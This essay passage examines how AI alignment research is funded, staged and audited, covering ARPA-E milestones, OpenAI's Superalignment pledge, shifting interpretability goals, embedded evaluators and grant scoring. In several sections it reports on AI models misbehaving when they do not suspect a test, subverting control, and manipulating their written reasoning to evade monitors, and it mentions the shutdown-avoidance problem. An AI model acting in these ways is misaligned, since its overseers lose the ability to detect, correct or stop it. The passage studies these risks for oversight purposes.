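Both published conditions concern resources. The funder can check whether Resolution has hired good people and whether it needs more computing power, but neither shows that the research is working. A team may need more computing power because its method is succeeding, or because the method is failing and it wants to try a bigger version. The conditions do keep money from sitting unused if hiring is slow. That is a real risk, since Resolution said in its launch post that it aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and that experienced researchers were in short supply. Adding a research milestone to the conditional part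 of the grant could have saved at most $52 million, about a third of the total.

There are reasons to accept this. Resolution plans to make several theoretical and experimental bets, acknowledges that all of them could fail, and expects to move between them. A milestone written in July 2026 might have tied it to the wrong bet. People also won't leave secure jobs for an organisation that could lose its funding after one bad result. If superintelligence may arrive within a few years, as Resolution believes, a slow review also uses up scarce time.

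Failure is harder to define. Resolution promises either progress towards higher-confidence alignment or evidence of why alignment is hard. Such evidence would be valuable, but a team can nearly always find some obstacles, so the funder should decide in advance which ones would change anyone's plans.

A research milestone may fit better in the next funding round. Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if it can show it has successfully explored many lines of research. Its researchers intend to prove safety guarantees under assumptions about training that real systems may not satisfy. They point out that debate between AI systems is useless if practical training can't reach the safe outcome the theory describes. A funder considering giving a billion dollars could ask them to predict how a real model will behave when one of those assumptions fails,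 and have an outside team test the prediction.

### How staged funding goes wrong

A team that proposes its own milestones has a reason to choose ones it is certain to reach. If every project passes, the cost per success in the $10 million example goes back to $100 million, and the milestones add only paperwork. Before the first payment, the funder can ask the team and an outsider how likely a pass is if the bridging argument is right, and how likely if it is wrong. If the two probabilities are close, the milestone isn't worth having. The outsider should also choose the test model and score the result. Even if that added $500,000 to the first stage, the cost per success would be $48 million, about half the figure for the easy milestone. The funder would have to accept seeing good teams fail, though. Drawing on experience at ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, Gerbi writes in *Building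 a Culture of Risk Taking* (2023) that many projects in high-risk programmes will miss their very demanding milestones.

ARPA-E also shows how a goal can change without a proper record. Consultants who examined the agency's internal data for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that at least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any change is probably higher, because the database did not flag edits to a milestone's target or date. Changing a milestone is often right, and ARPA-E's staff were supposed to do it as they learned more. But unless the funder keeps the old target, nobody can later tell whether a project recovered or was given an easier test.

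The remedy is a dated log of milestone changes that records the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and whether the team had seen its results when it asked for the change. Each entry takes a few minutes. The bigger problem is that some teams will keep an outdated milestone to avoid a visible change, so the funder has to treat well-explained changes as normal. ARIA documented its changes fairly well. It kept the first thesis online, and an appendix to the second records that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, "TA2", and gave that label to applications. Without the appendix, a reader might think that the original TA2 had continued.

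Funders can also be unwilling to end projects early. US law gives ARPA-E's programme directors "the authority and obligation" to recommend ending projects that fall short, and they rated every project green, yellow or red each quarter. Red meant a project had missed a significant go/no-go milestone and might not recover. About 39 per cent of projects got a red rating in at least one quarter, but the agency ended only 25 of 440 (about 6 per cent) early. On average, it extended projects by half a year and added $200,000 to their budgets.

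These figures don't prove that ARPA-E was too soft. About a third of red projects had a better rating by the next quarter, although gaps in the database make it hard to know how many had improved and how many had been given new targets. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ’em* that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timeline was cut by staff also produced fewer short-term results than other projects of similar final size. Staff may have picked the right projects to cut, or the cuts may have disrupted the work.

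To make stopping easier, the agreement can end payments after a missed milestone unless someone argues in writing for continuing. Someone who did not champion the grant should decide whether to continue. The funder should also pay for an orderly end, so that researchers don't lose their jobs overnight. In the $10 million example, paying $250,000 for each stopped project would raise the cost per success only from about $42 million to $44 million. The funder would also need staff time to learn from the projects it stops, as the National Academies panel urged ARPA-E to do, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*.

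Long theoretical work has the opposite problem, because a funder may stop it too early. Azoulay and colleagues consider the DARPA approach a poor fit for basic research, where intermediate goals are hard to define. They cite an earlier study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets its scientists change direction freely. Those scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified ones whose government grants had set aims. Publishing high-impact papers is different from keeping promises, but the result is still a good reason not to demand quarterly proof of progress from mathematicians.

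Suppose only 40 per cent of the projects that would eventually succeed pass an early milestone, and 20 per cent of the rest still pass. The cost per success rises to about $75 million. Now suppose a longer first stage brings the 40 per cent back up to 80. If that stage costs $3 million instead of $1 million, and a full project still costs $10 million, the cost per success falls to about $60 million, even though the funder spends more on each project that fails the milestone.

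During that longer stage, the funder can ask which approaches the team has ruled out and why. ARIA planned to let its own theorists change direction every quarter or even every month, and to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. That suits theory better than a fixed list of theorems, but a group can build on its own results for years without getting closer to a real system, so the funder should still set a date, perhaps three years away, for a test outside the group. AI systems that can prove research-level theorems may justify an earlier date if the work was held up by a missing proof, but not if the team is still looking for the right definition.

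## Auditing the research agendas of AI companies

ARIA could drop its machine-learning strand because it had not yet paid anybody to carry it out. Nobody outside an AI company can drop part of the company's alignment research in this way. The company funds the work, employs the researchers and sells the models they are supposed to make safe, and it rarely publishes anything like a proposal, a budget or a final report. An outsider has to collect the company's promises from blog posts and essays and compare them with what happened later.

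### Whom the promises persuade

Managers at an AI company can look at failed experiments and question the researchers directly, so they don't need a public promise to decide what to fund. Public promises mostly influence recruits deciding where to work, customers deciding whether to trust the product, and regulators deciding how much to allow. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the company's best-known alignment promise, is partly a job advertisement. It tells machine learning experts that aligning superintelligence is "a tractable machine learning problem" and that now is the time to switch fields. A researcher who believed this might devote several years of their career to the problem.

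A company can also use an alignment promise to justify building more capable AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues for building an automated AI researcher partly because it could help solve alignment. The same system would speed up work on more capable models. OpenAI adds that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement by AI desirable, and that it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough. Still, OpenAI has a motive to stay optimistic about the alignment research, because if that research disappoints, the company loses one of its reasons for building a very valuable product.

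Company researchers don't necessarily do worse work because of this. They can try their methods on the strongest models and put a good method into use within weeks, and a dangerous product would hurt their employer. But outsiders can barely audit a company's agenda, though people inside the company can audit it better than any foundation could.

### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Its goal was "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast computing power to scale up its work. To make the automated researcher trustworthy, the team would use AI to help evaluate tasks that people find hard to judge, search the model for bad behaviour and worrying internal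 activity, and test the whole process on deliberately misaligned models.

OpenAI's Superalignment announcement was easier to audit than most alignment promises. It set a four-year deadline for solving the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence, and under a footnote, success required evidence that persuaded other researchers in machine learning and safety. OpenAI also said that it might fail. But the announcement opens with a larger promise, to solve the problem of steering and controlling AI "much smarter than us" within the same four years. An auditor would have to ask whether the "core technical challenges" make up that whole problem or only part of it.

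The pledge of computing power was harder to check. OpenAI dedicated 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the four years. This fixed the amount in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the four years, it could keep the pledge by using 2 per cent of the total for superalignment. In a post quoted by AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike called the pledge "the largest investment in alignment ever made", although OpenAI had only announced it at that point.

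Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than eleven months after announcing it. The company said it was integrating the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had also never settled how to calculate the amount, so it was unclear whether the team was due an equal share each year or most of it at the end. Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but Leike's public complaint supports their account. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure that would confirm or refute it.

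The team did produce research, including the weak-to-strong study. In June 2024, after the team had disbanded, OpenAI published work by former members on interpreting GPT-4 and on a model that helps people find mistakes in code. OpenAI had also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. These outputs fit parts of the 2023 plan but fall far short of an automated alignment researcher.

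The deadline is July 2027, so anyone compiling a base rate should still record the promise as pending, although OpenAI's own statements make success look very unlikely. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and there probably won't be one soon without help from more powerful AI.

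OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline for superalignment in its 2023 plan. An automated researcher was only the intermediate step in that plan, so OpenAI has now scheduled something very similar to the intermediate step for after the final result was due. The two targets aren't identical, since the 2028 system is meant to do AI research in general and may need to be more capable.

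OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has met a smaller goal: building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive promised this in October 2025. OpenAI defines such an assistant as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. To check the claim, an outsider would need success rates for the tasks that take days, from a scorer OpenAI didn't build.

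Press coverage can also exaggerate how well a company has kept a promise. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers because agents now did much of that work. According to OpenAI's post, attendance had fallen for several teams, but only one had stopped holding office hours.

In its two September 2026 posts, OpenAI reported on the research promise it had met but did not mention Superalignment, a much larger promise due ten months later.

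### Interpretability's changing aims

The stated aim of interpretability research, which several companies pursue, has changed gradually, so an auditor has to compare the wording from different years. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic hoped that researchers might eventually inspect a model in something like a code review, which could find unsafe features or "provide strong guarantees of safety". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the weaker but much nearer target that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly on a full "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

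Amodei's evidence included an exercise in which Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and asked several teams to find it. More than one team succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but the exercise has the same weakness as testing a probe on planted lies.

Nobody can score Anthropic's 2027 interpretability target until the company defines "reliably" and "most". An outside group could then plant 20 different problems in copies of a model and count how many the interpretability team finds, how many false alarms it raises, and how many of the problems ordinary testing finds on its own. Anthropic could also log problems that nobody planted and record whether interpretability tools flagged each one before another method did. Neither approach would count unplanted problems that go undetected.

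Google DeepMind had tested sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular method, a month before Amodei's essay. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept a person can recognise, such as a city or an insult.

The DeepMind team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples, and one that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In OpenAI's 2024 work on GPT-4, when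 researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features had missed much of what the model was using.

In December 2025 the DeepMind team published a paper that turned away from reverse-engineering whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed choosing a safety problem, finding a task on which researchers can measure progress, and trying the simplest method first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had argued in May, within weeks of Amodei's essay, that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several.

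There is a good case that this was an honest correction. The team could have dropped its method quietly, but it published a comparison in which a simple rival did better, named that rival, and changed its research plans. The correction also came fairly quickly, about a year and a half after the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular, whereas nanomedicine took thirty years to get a broad survey of whether its particles reached tumours.

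There is also a good case that earlier claims went too far. Linear probes are old and need little compute, so researchers could have made the comparison near the start. In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research publicly questioned whether the field's explanations of models were good enough to be useful. The method stayed popular anyway, and the *Shallow review* lists four times as many outputs for it as for lie and deception detectors.

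The correction seems honest, but it doesn't excuse the earlier reasoning. Researchers had found features that people could recognise, and too many readers took this as evidence that the features would help to vet a dangerous model. Hardly anyone had tested that bridging argument. The DeepMind result doesn't rule out Amodei's target, because the team knew it was looking for harmful requests, and autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. The pragmatic approach also needs a bridging argument, since a method that works on today's task may fail on a more capable model. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued publicly for continuing to pursue full understanding.

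Companies now use interpretability when they prepare a release, though in a smaller role than the early promises suggested. Anthropic first included it in its pre-release tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. Researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This evidence is valuable because ordinary tests can't easily show whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. In January 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its research on probes, the simpler method that had outperformed the autoencoders, had informed its monitors for misuse of Gemini.

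By November 2026, OpenAI had arranged for Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse the internals of its models during training. OpenAI described the work as training run monitoring, debugging and alignment, mainly for its own researchers (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after that arrangement, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. It doesn't list interpretability as a separate safeguard, though interpretability may contribute to some of these. None of these examples shows a company holding back a model because of what interpretability found. Pachocki compares interpretability to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms while the behaviour of the whole "evades a description we can fully understand".

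### What outside assessors examine

In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". Their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes, according to the passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

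OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Goodfire, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of their pilots. OpenAI had also begun to develop safety cases for its training runs, and described its early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

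| Check | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it manages them | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control in training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | OpenAI agrees the run and the access |
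| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Safeguards, operations and incidents in training | OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" |

All of these examine models, tests and safeguards, but none is meant to assess whether a company's alignment research is likely to deliver what the company promised. The same gap appears outside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends starting with at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Those priorities make sense, because a model escaping its controls today would be more urgent than a research goal for 2028.

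METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to checking a claim about research. It assesses how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which bears on any plan to hand alignment over to automated researchers. But faster research may still go in the wrong direction. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that redactions had affected the evidence, so readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgment of evidence they can't fully see.

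The new access could support an audit of research promises if companies widened its scope. Amodei's wording includes "commitments", which would cover a pledge of computing power, and an evaluator with access to the accounts could check such a pledge in a day or two. Apollo Research is already assessing specific claims at OpenAI, including claims about whether training gave models a reason to subvert control. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. An assessor could test the claim "this interpretability method will find problems nobody planted" in the same way.

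Assessors could also use safety cases to audit a company's research agenda. If the company has worked on interpretability for years, they can ask which claims in its current safety case depend on interpretability results. If none do, the research may still prove useful later, but the company shouldn't cite it as a reason to trust its present model.

One of OpenAI's rules would make such an audit harder. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Researchers tend to be franker about their doubts in conversation than in writing, and an auditor would want to know about those doubts. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something, which partly remedies the problem.

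Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent or have enough access. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had itself disclosed the social ties. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are well chosen. Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI, says its access is not "employee-like". It will report which access requests OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits mattered.

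### What a company can do itself

The easiest step is for each company to publish a dated list of its research promises. Each entry would give the original wording, the deadline, the test for success, the resources pledged and the latest result, and the company would keep old entries when it changed its plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several dated goals, and OpenAI later reported a result for its research intern goal. Neither seems to keep a single list that includes the promises that went badly. A list might make researchers more cautious about announcing ambitious goals, which would probably be an improvement for goals such as solving superintelligence alignment in four years.

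Companies have tried review from outside the team, but mostly for safety reports. When METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers automated research, it had seen a draft of an internal review of the same report and five passages missing from the public version. For an earlier pilot report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A company could have its three or four largest alignment agendas reviewed this way once a year. The reviewer would need to see failed experiments and should not report to the head of the agenda. Spending a week of a senior researcher's time on a review is expensive at an AI company, but it costs far less than another year of work on an agenda that isn't working.

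Publishing negative results has the best record so far. DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders gave other laboratories a reason to compare their methods with a linear probe. Pachocki disclosed that OpenAI can rely less and less on its main method of monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He called this method the company's "primary bet" in this area. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep some failures private, since competitors can save money by reading about them, but they can usually publish the result of a comparison without revealing how they train their models.

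No company appears to have named a person who can end an alignment agenda against the wishes of the people running it. At DeepMind, the researchers themselves decided to move away from sparse autoencoders. OpenAI's Superalignment team ended after its leaders left, with no published test of whether its research was failing. Naming such a person and writing down the conditions for stopping would make these decisions easier to examine.

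The power to end an alignment agenda is riskier in a company than in a foundation because the company can give the freed chips to a product team. A foundation that ends a weak grant can give the money to another safety project. The rule should therefore keep the freed staff and computing power in alignment research for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and require the company to publish its reason for stopping. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in May 2024, it would have had to disclose how much computing power the Superalignment team was giving up.

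## Evaluating grants after the money is spent

Most alignment grants seem to end as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, without any published test of whether the research worked. A retrospective evaluation provides such a test by comparing what a grant produced with what the funder expected. The result can depend heavily on how far back the evaluator looks and what they count. Two American studies in the 1960s made different choices and reached nearly opposite conclusions about basic research.

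### Hindsight and TRACES

The US Defense Department used Project Hindsight to try to find out what it had gained from about $10 billion of research spending since the Second World War. Teams of specialists compared 20 recent weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a night-vision scope, with the equipment they replaced. They then traced the new technology back to "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it. The teams, which had about three months each, identified 710 events (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project HINDSIGHT*, 1969). Sherwin and Isenson (1967) classified 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from "undirected" science, which aims to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

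The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study, IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemical technique). About 70 per cent of the events behind them were "non-mission" research, done without special regard for any application. The report concludes that all five innovations originated in such research.

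| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 pieces of military equipment | 5 civilian innovations |
| Period | After 1945, so about 20 years | Back to the 1850s |
| Share of events from research with no use in view | 0.3% | about 70% |

Critics of Project Hindsight said it looked back over too short a period. Kostoff (1995) points out in *Federal Research Impact Assessment* that non-mission research peaks about three decades before an innovation, while mission-oriented research peaks only about one decade before, so a 20-year window misses much of the basic science.

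The TRACES figures allow a rough check of this explanation. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. Out of 100 events, 70 would be non-mission, and a 20-year window would keep 21 of them. It would probably keep between 19 and 30 of the other 30, so non-mission research would still make up 41 to 53 per cent of the events kept. The window therefore explains some of the gap, but it can't reduce the non-mission share from 70 per cent to anywhere near 0.3 per cent.

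Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases and the definitions. The Hindsight teams looked only at what was new in each upgrade and left out the science that both generations of equipment shared, such as Newton's laws. The TRACES teams each classified their own events, and under a strict reading of their definitions, research aimed at some other application could count as non-mission. Each study also favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

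Both studies worked backwards from successes, so neither can provide a base rate. Kostoff says funders prefer this direction because they rarely keep the records needed to follow grants forward and have "little interest in examining research that may have gone nowhere".

Funders should base the time window for evaluating a grant on what its proposal promised. An alignment funder who evaluates every grant after two years will favour projects like the hypothetical lie-detecting probe over mathematical theory. But waiting longer isn't always fairer. If the funder expects superhuman AI within ten years and wants research that will help by then, a theory that takes thirty years to become useful fails at that task, however good it is.

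### Sempere's 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere started from the grants awarded, so he could find failures as well as successes. In 2021 he looked at the grants the Long-Term Future Fund had made in November 2018 and April 2019, which gave the grantees at least two years to produce something. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and consulted few other people, aiming for 80 per cent of the value of a full evaluation in 20 per cent of the time.

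| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, met or beat expectations. Treating the 23 as a random sample of similar grants gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 29 to 67 per cent. Sempere had very little information about six of the grants. If all six failed, the share is 48 per cent, and if all six succeeded, it is 74 per cent (17 of 23). Allowing for sampling error as well widens the range to between 29 and 87 per cent. These six grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the others.

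He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Counting them would widen the range of possible shares for the two rounds to 39 to 79 per cent, before sampling error. The omission was honest, but it could skew the results, because evaluators in a small field are likely to know the best-connected grantees, who may have done better or worse than the rest.

Sempere described the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate" and found it intuitively disappointing, though he added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He doesn't explain how he got that figure. The closest match is the 41 per cent of the money that went to grants that met or beat expectations. He also warned that his judgements were speculative and that he lacked inside information. He followed up on some of the grantees he could find little about, and several had produced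 work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Even a perfectly accurate table would not measure progress on alignment, because Sempere judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund had given for it, or something similarly valuable. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, as more successful than expected. Average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. But he wrote that the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors or changed society more broadly, which was still uncertain. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected because the centre had survived and become financially independent, but he thought the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier.

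A rating against expectations also depends on how high the expectations were, so a funder who expects very little of every project can reach 100 per cent. The fund hadn't published a probability of success for each grant, so Sempere had to reconstruct its expectations from short write-ups while already knowing the outcomes.

### What followed

Several people asked for more evaluations like Sempere's, but few appeared. In 2022 an outside critic found that EA Funds, the group that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, had received about $50 million and never published an assessment of its past grants. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund told donors that it was evaluating its "upskilling" grants, which pay people to learn the skills for a new field, and hoped to share data within months. In 2024 one of its managers wrote that the fund had commissioned some evaluations but was "unhappy with the results".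 The fund doesn't appear to have published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations were poor or the fund disliked their findings.

In July 2022 a fund paid a small company $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, which is that an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The fund did not pay in stages. In a public dispute over the grant almost two years later, a critic reported finding no trace of the game. The fund manager who had assessed the application replied that he probably wouldn't make the grant again. He also said that most early-stage ventures produce nothing, and that the fund had made the grant when money was unusually plentiful. Another manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours.

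Nobody could settle whether the grant was a bad decision or a reasonable gamble that lost. If the fund had written down a 15 per cent chance of a finished game in 2022, the missing game would be unsurprising, and people could instead debate whether that chance was worth $100,000. If it had written down 90 per cent, the fund could have learned something about judging games companies.

A finished game might not have settled the argument either. Some of the same people disagreed about *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had over 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it, and another had met several people who learned safety ideas from it, but none of them cited a survey of players.

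Training programmes such as AI Safety Camp and MATS, which help newcomers do research, are easier to evaluate in one respect, because former participants can report whether they now work in the field. But many of them might have entered it anyway. Suppose 80 of 100 participants work in AI safety two years later, and so do 60 of the 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programme's contribution is then closer to 20 people than to 80, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 32. This comparison doesn't measure whether those people's research brings safe AI any closer.

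Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a grant-by-grant evaluation of its alignment portfolio in 2025 or 2026.

### A list of grants without results

Manifund's *Trace* database combines public records of AI safety grants, so evaluators can find many of them in one place. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003. Sempere's 23 grants equal about 0.5% of the number of grants in the database and about 0.03% of the money.

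Trace has sections for grants, funders, recipients and charts, but none for outcomes. Because it relies on public records, it can also miss private grants and those that funders are slow to list. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, with grants worth $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on them publicly. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's public database omits the $160 million grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Rejected applications usually aren't public.

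The list is still useful because evaluators can sample from it. An evaluator could learn much more by picking 50 alignment grants at random and finding out what each produced than by arguing again about a video game. Funders could make this easier by adding to each record what the grantee promised, when it was due, and what happened.

The grantmaking.ai platform could also produce some of the missing forecasts. *We're building grantmaking.ai* invites experts to publish their opinions on what should receive funding and "build a public track record". An opinion such as "this team deserves support" can't be scored, so reviewers would need to predict results that somebody can later check.

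### Preparing the evaluation at the award

Much of a good evaluation happens before the grantee receives any money. The programme officer writes down each promise with a date, a test and the probability that it will come true. This takes a few minutes if the officer has already listed the claims in the proposal and estimated the links in its theory of change. The record has to be permanent, since people's memories of what they expected tend to drift towards what happened.

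The funder also chooses the evaluator and the evaluation dates at this point. If it waits, supporters of a disappointing project can keep asking for another year, and critics can judge a good project before it is finished. Two dates will often work better than one. For the probe, the funder could evaluate the promised tests on larger models in December 2027, then allow until December 2028 for trying the probe on lies that nobody planted.

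The evaluator should be someone who neither championed nor opposed the grant. In 2021 the head of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that received enough votes on an internet forum, whatever its conclusion. This could attract outsiders cheaply, but it would give them a reason to pick the grants readers most enjoy arguing about. Naming a backup evaluator would have helped with the five grants Sempere left out.

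When the first date arrives, the evaluator lists the outputs and separately assesses whether they strengthened or weakened the bridging argument. A team might publish excellent code and show that its probe only recognises planted lies. That finding weakens the bridging argument, but it is useful because other funders can stop paying for similar probes. A team that publishes five papers on planted lies and never tests other kinds has more outputs but has taught the funder less about whether the promise holds.

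The funder next estimates what would have happened without the grant. It can ask applicants beforehand what they will do if rejected, then check what the rejected ones did. Some will have found money elsewhere and finished the same project. The best comparison is between applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. If the funder can't separate them, it can draw lots, which would make the comparison much fairer. Tracking rejected applicants also shows the funder which successes it missed. Many won't answer a survey from a funder that rejected them, so the application form should ask permission to look up their later work.

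The Long-Term Future Fund could run a version of this test on its old grants. When it raised its standard at the end of 2022, it calculated that 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new one. An evaluator could check whether those grants turned out worse than the rest. If they didn't, the fund's scores are probably less informative than its managers think.

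### Scoring three promises

Suppose two programme officers each made three probability forecasts about the $200,000 probe grant. Each forecast is conditional on the promises above it coming true, and is scored only if they do.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the promise came true and 0 if it did not:

> Brier score = sum of (probability − result)² ÷ number of promises

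A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Promise | Her forecast | His forecast | Result | Her squared error | His squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team builds and tests the probe by December 2027 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| It catches planted lies in three larger models | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| It catches lies that nobody planted, by December 2028 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
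| Average | | | | 0.087 | 0.18 |

She did better overall. He still beat a forecaster who always says 50 per cent, because he was right about the easy promises, but he was badly wrong about the one that tested the bridging argument. The funder should therefore report scores on that kind of promise separately, because otherwise an officer can look well calibrated by correctly predicting that teams will publish papers.

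Three promises are far too few to judge either officer. If the probe had caught the unplanted lies, her score would have been 0.22 and his about 0.05, so who looks better depends on a single result. The funder needs dozens of forecasts from each person. If an officer gives each of 50 independent promises a 30 per cent chance, about 15 should come true, and anything from 9 to 21 would be consistent with good judgement.

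Funders can't score the fourth link in the probe's theory of change by 2028. That link is the claim that the probe will expose a superhuman system's lies in time to prevent a disaster. Funders should keep it on the record as pending, and a forecaster with an excellent score on the other three links may have no special insight into this one.

### Harm, caution and cost

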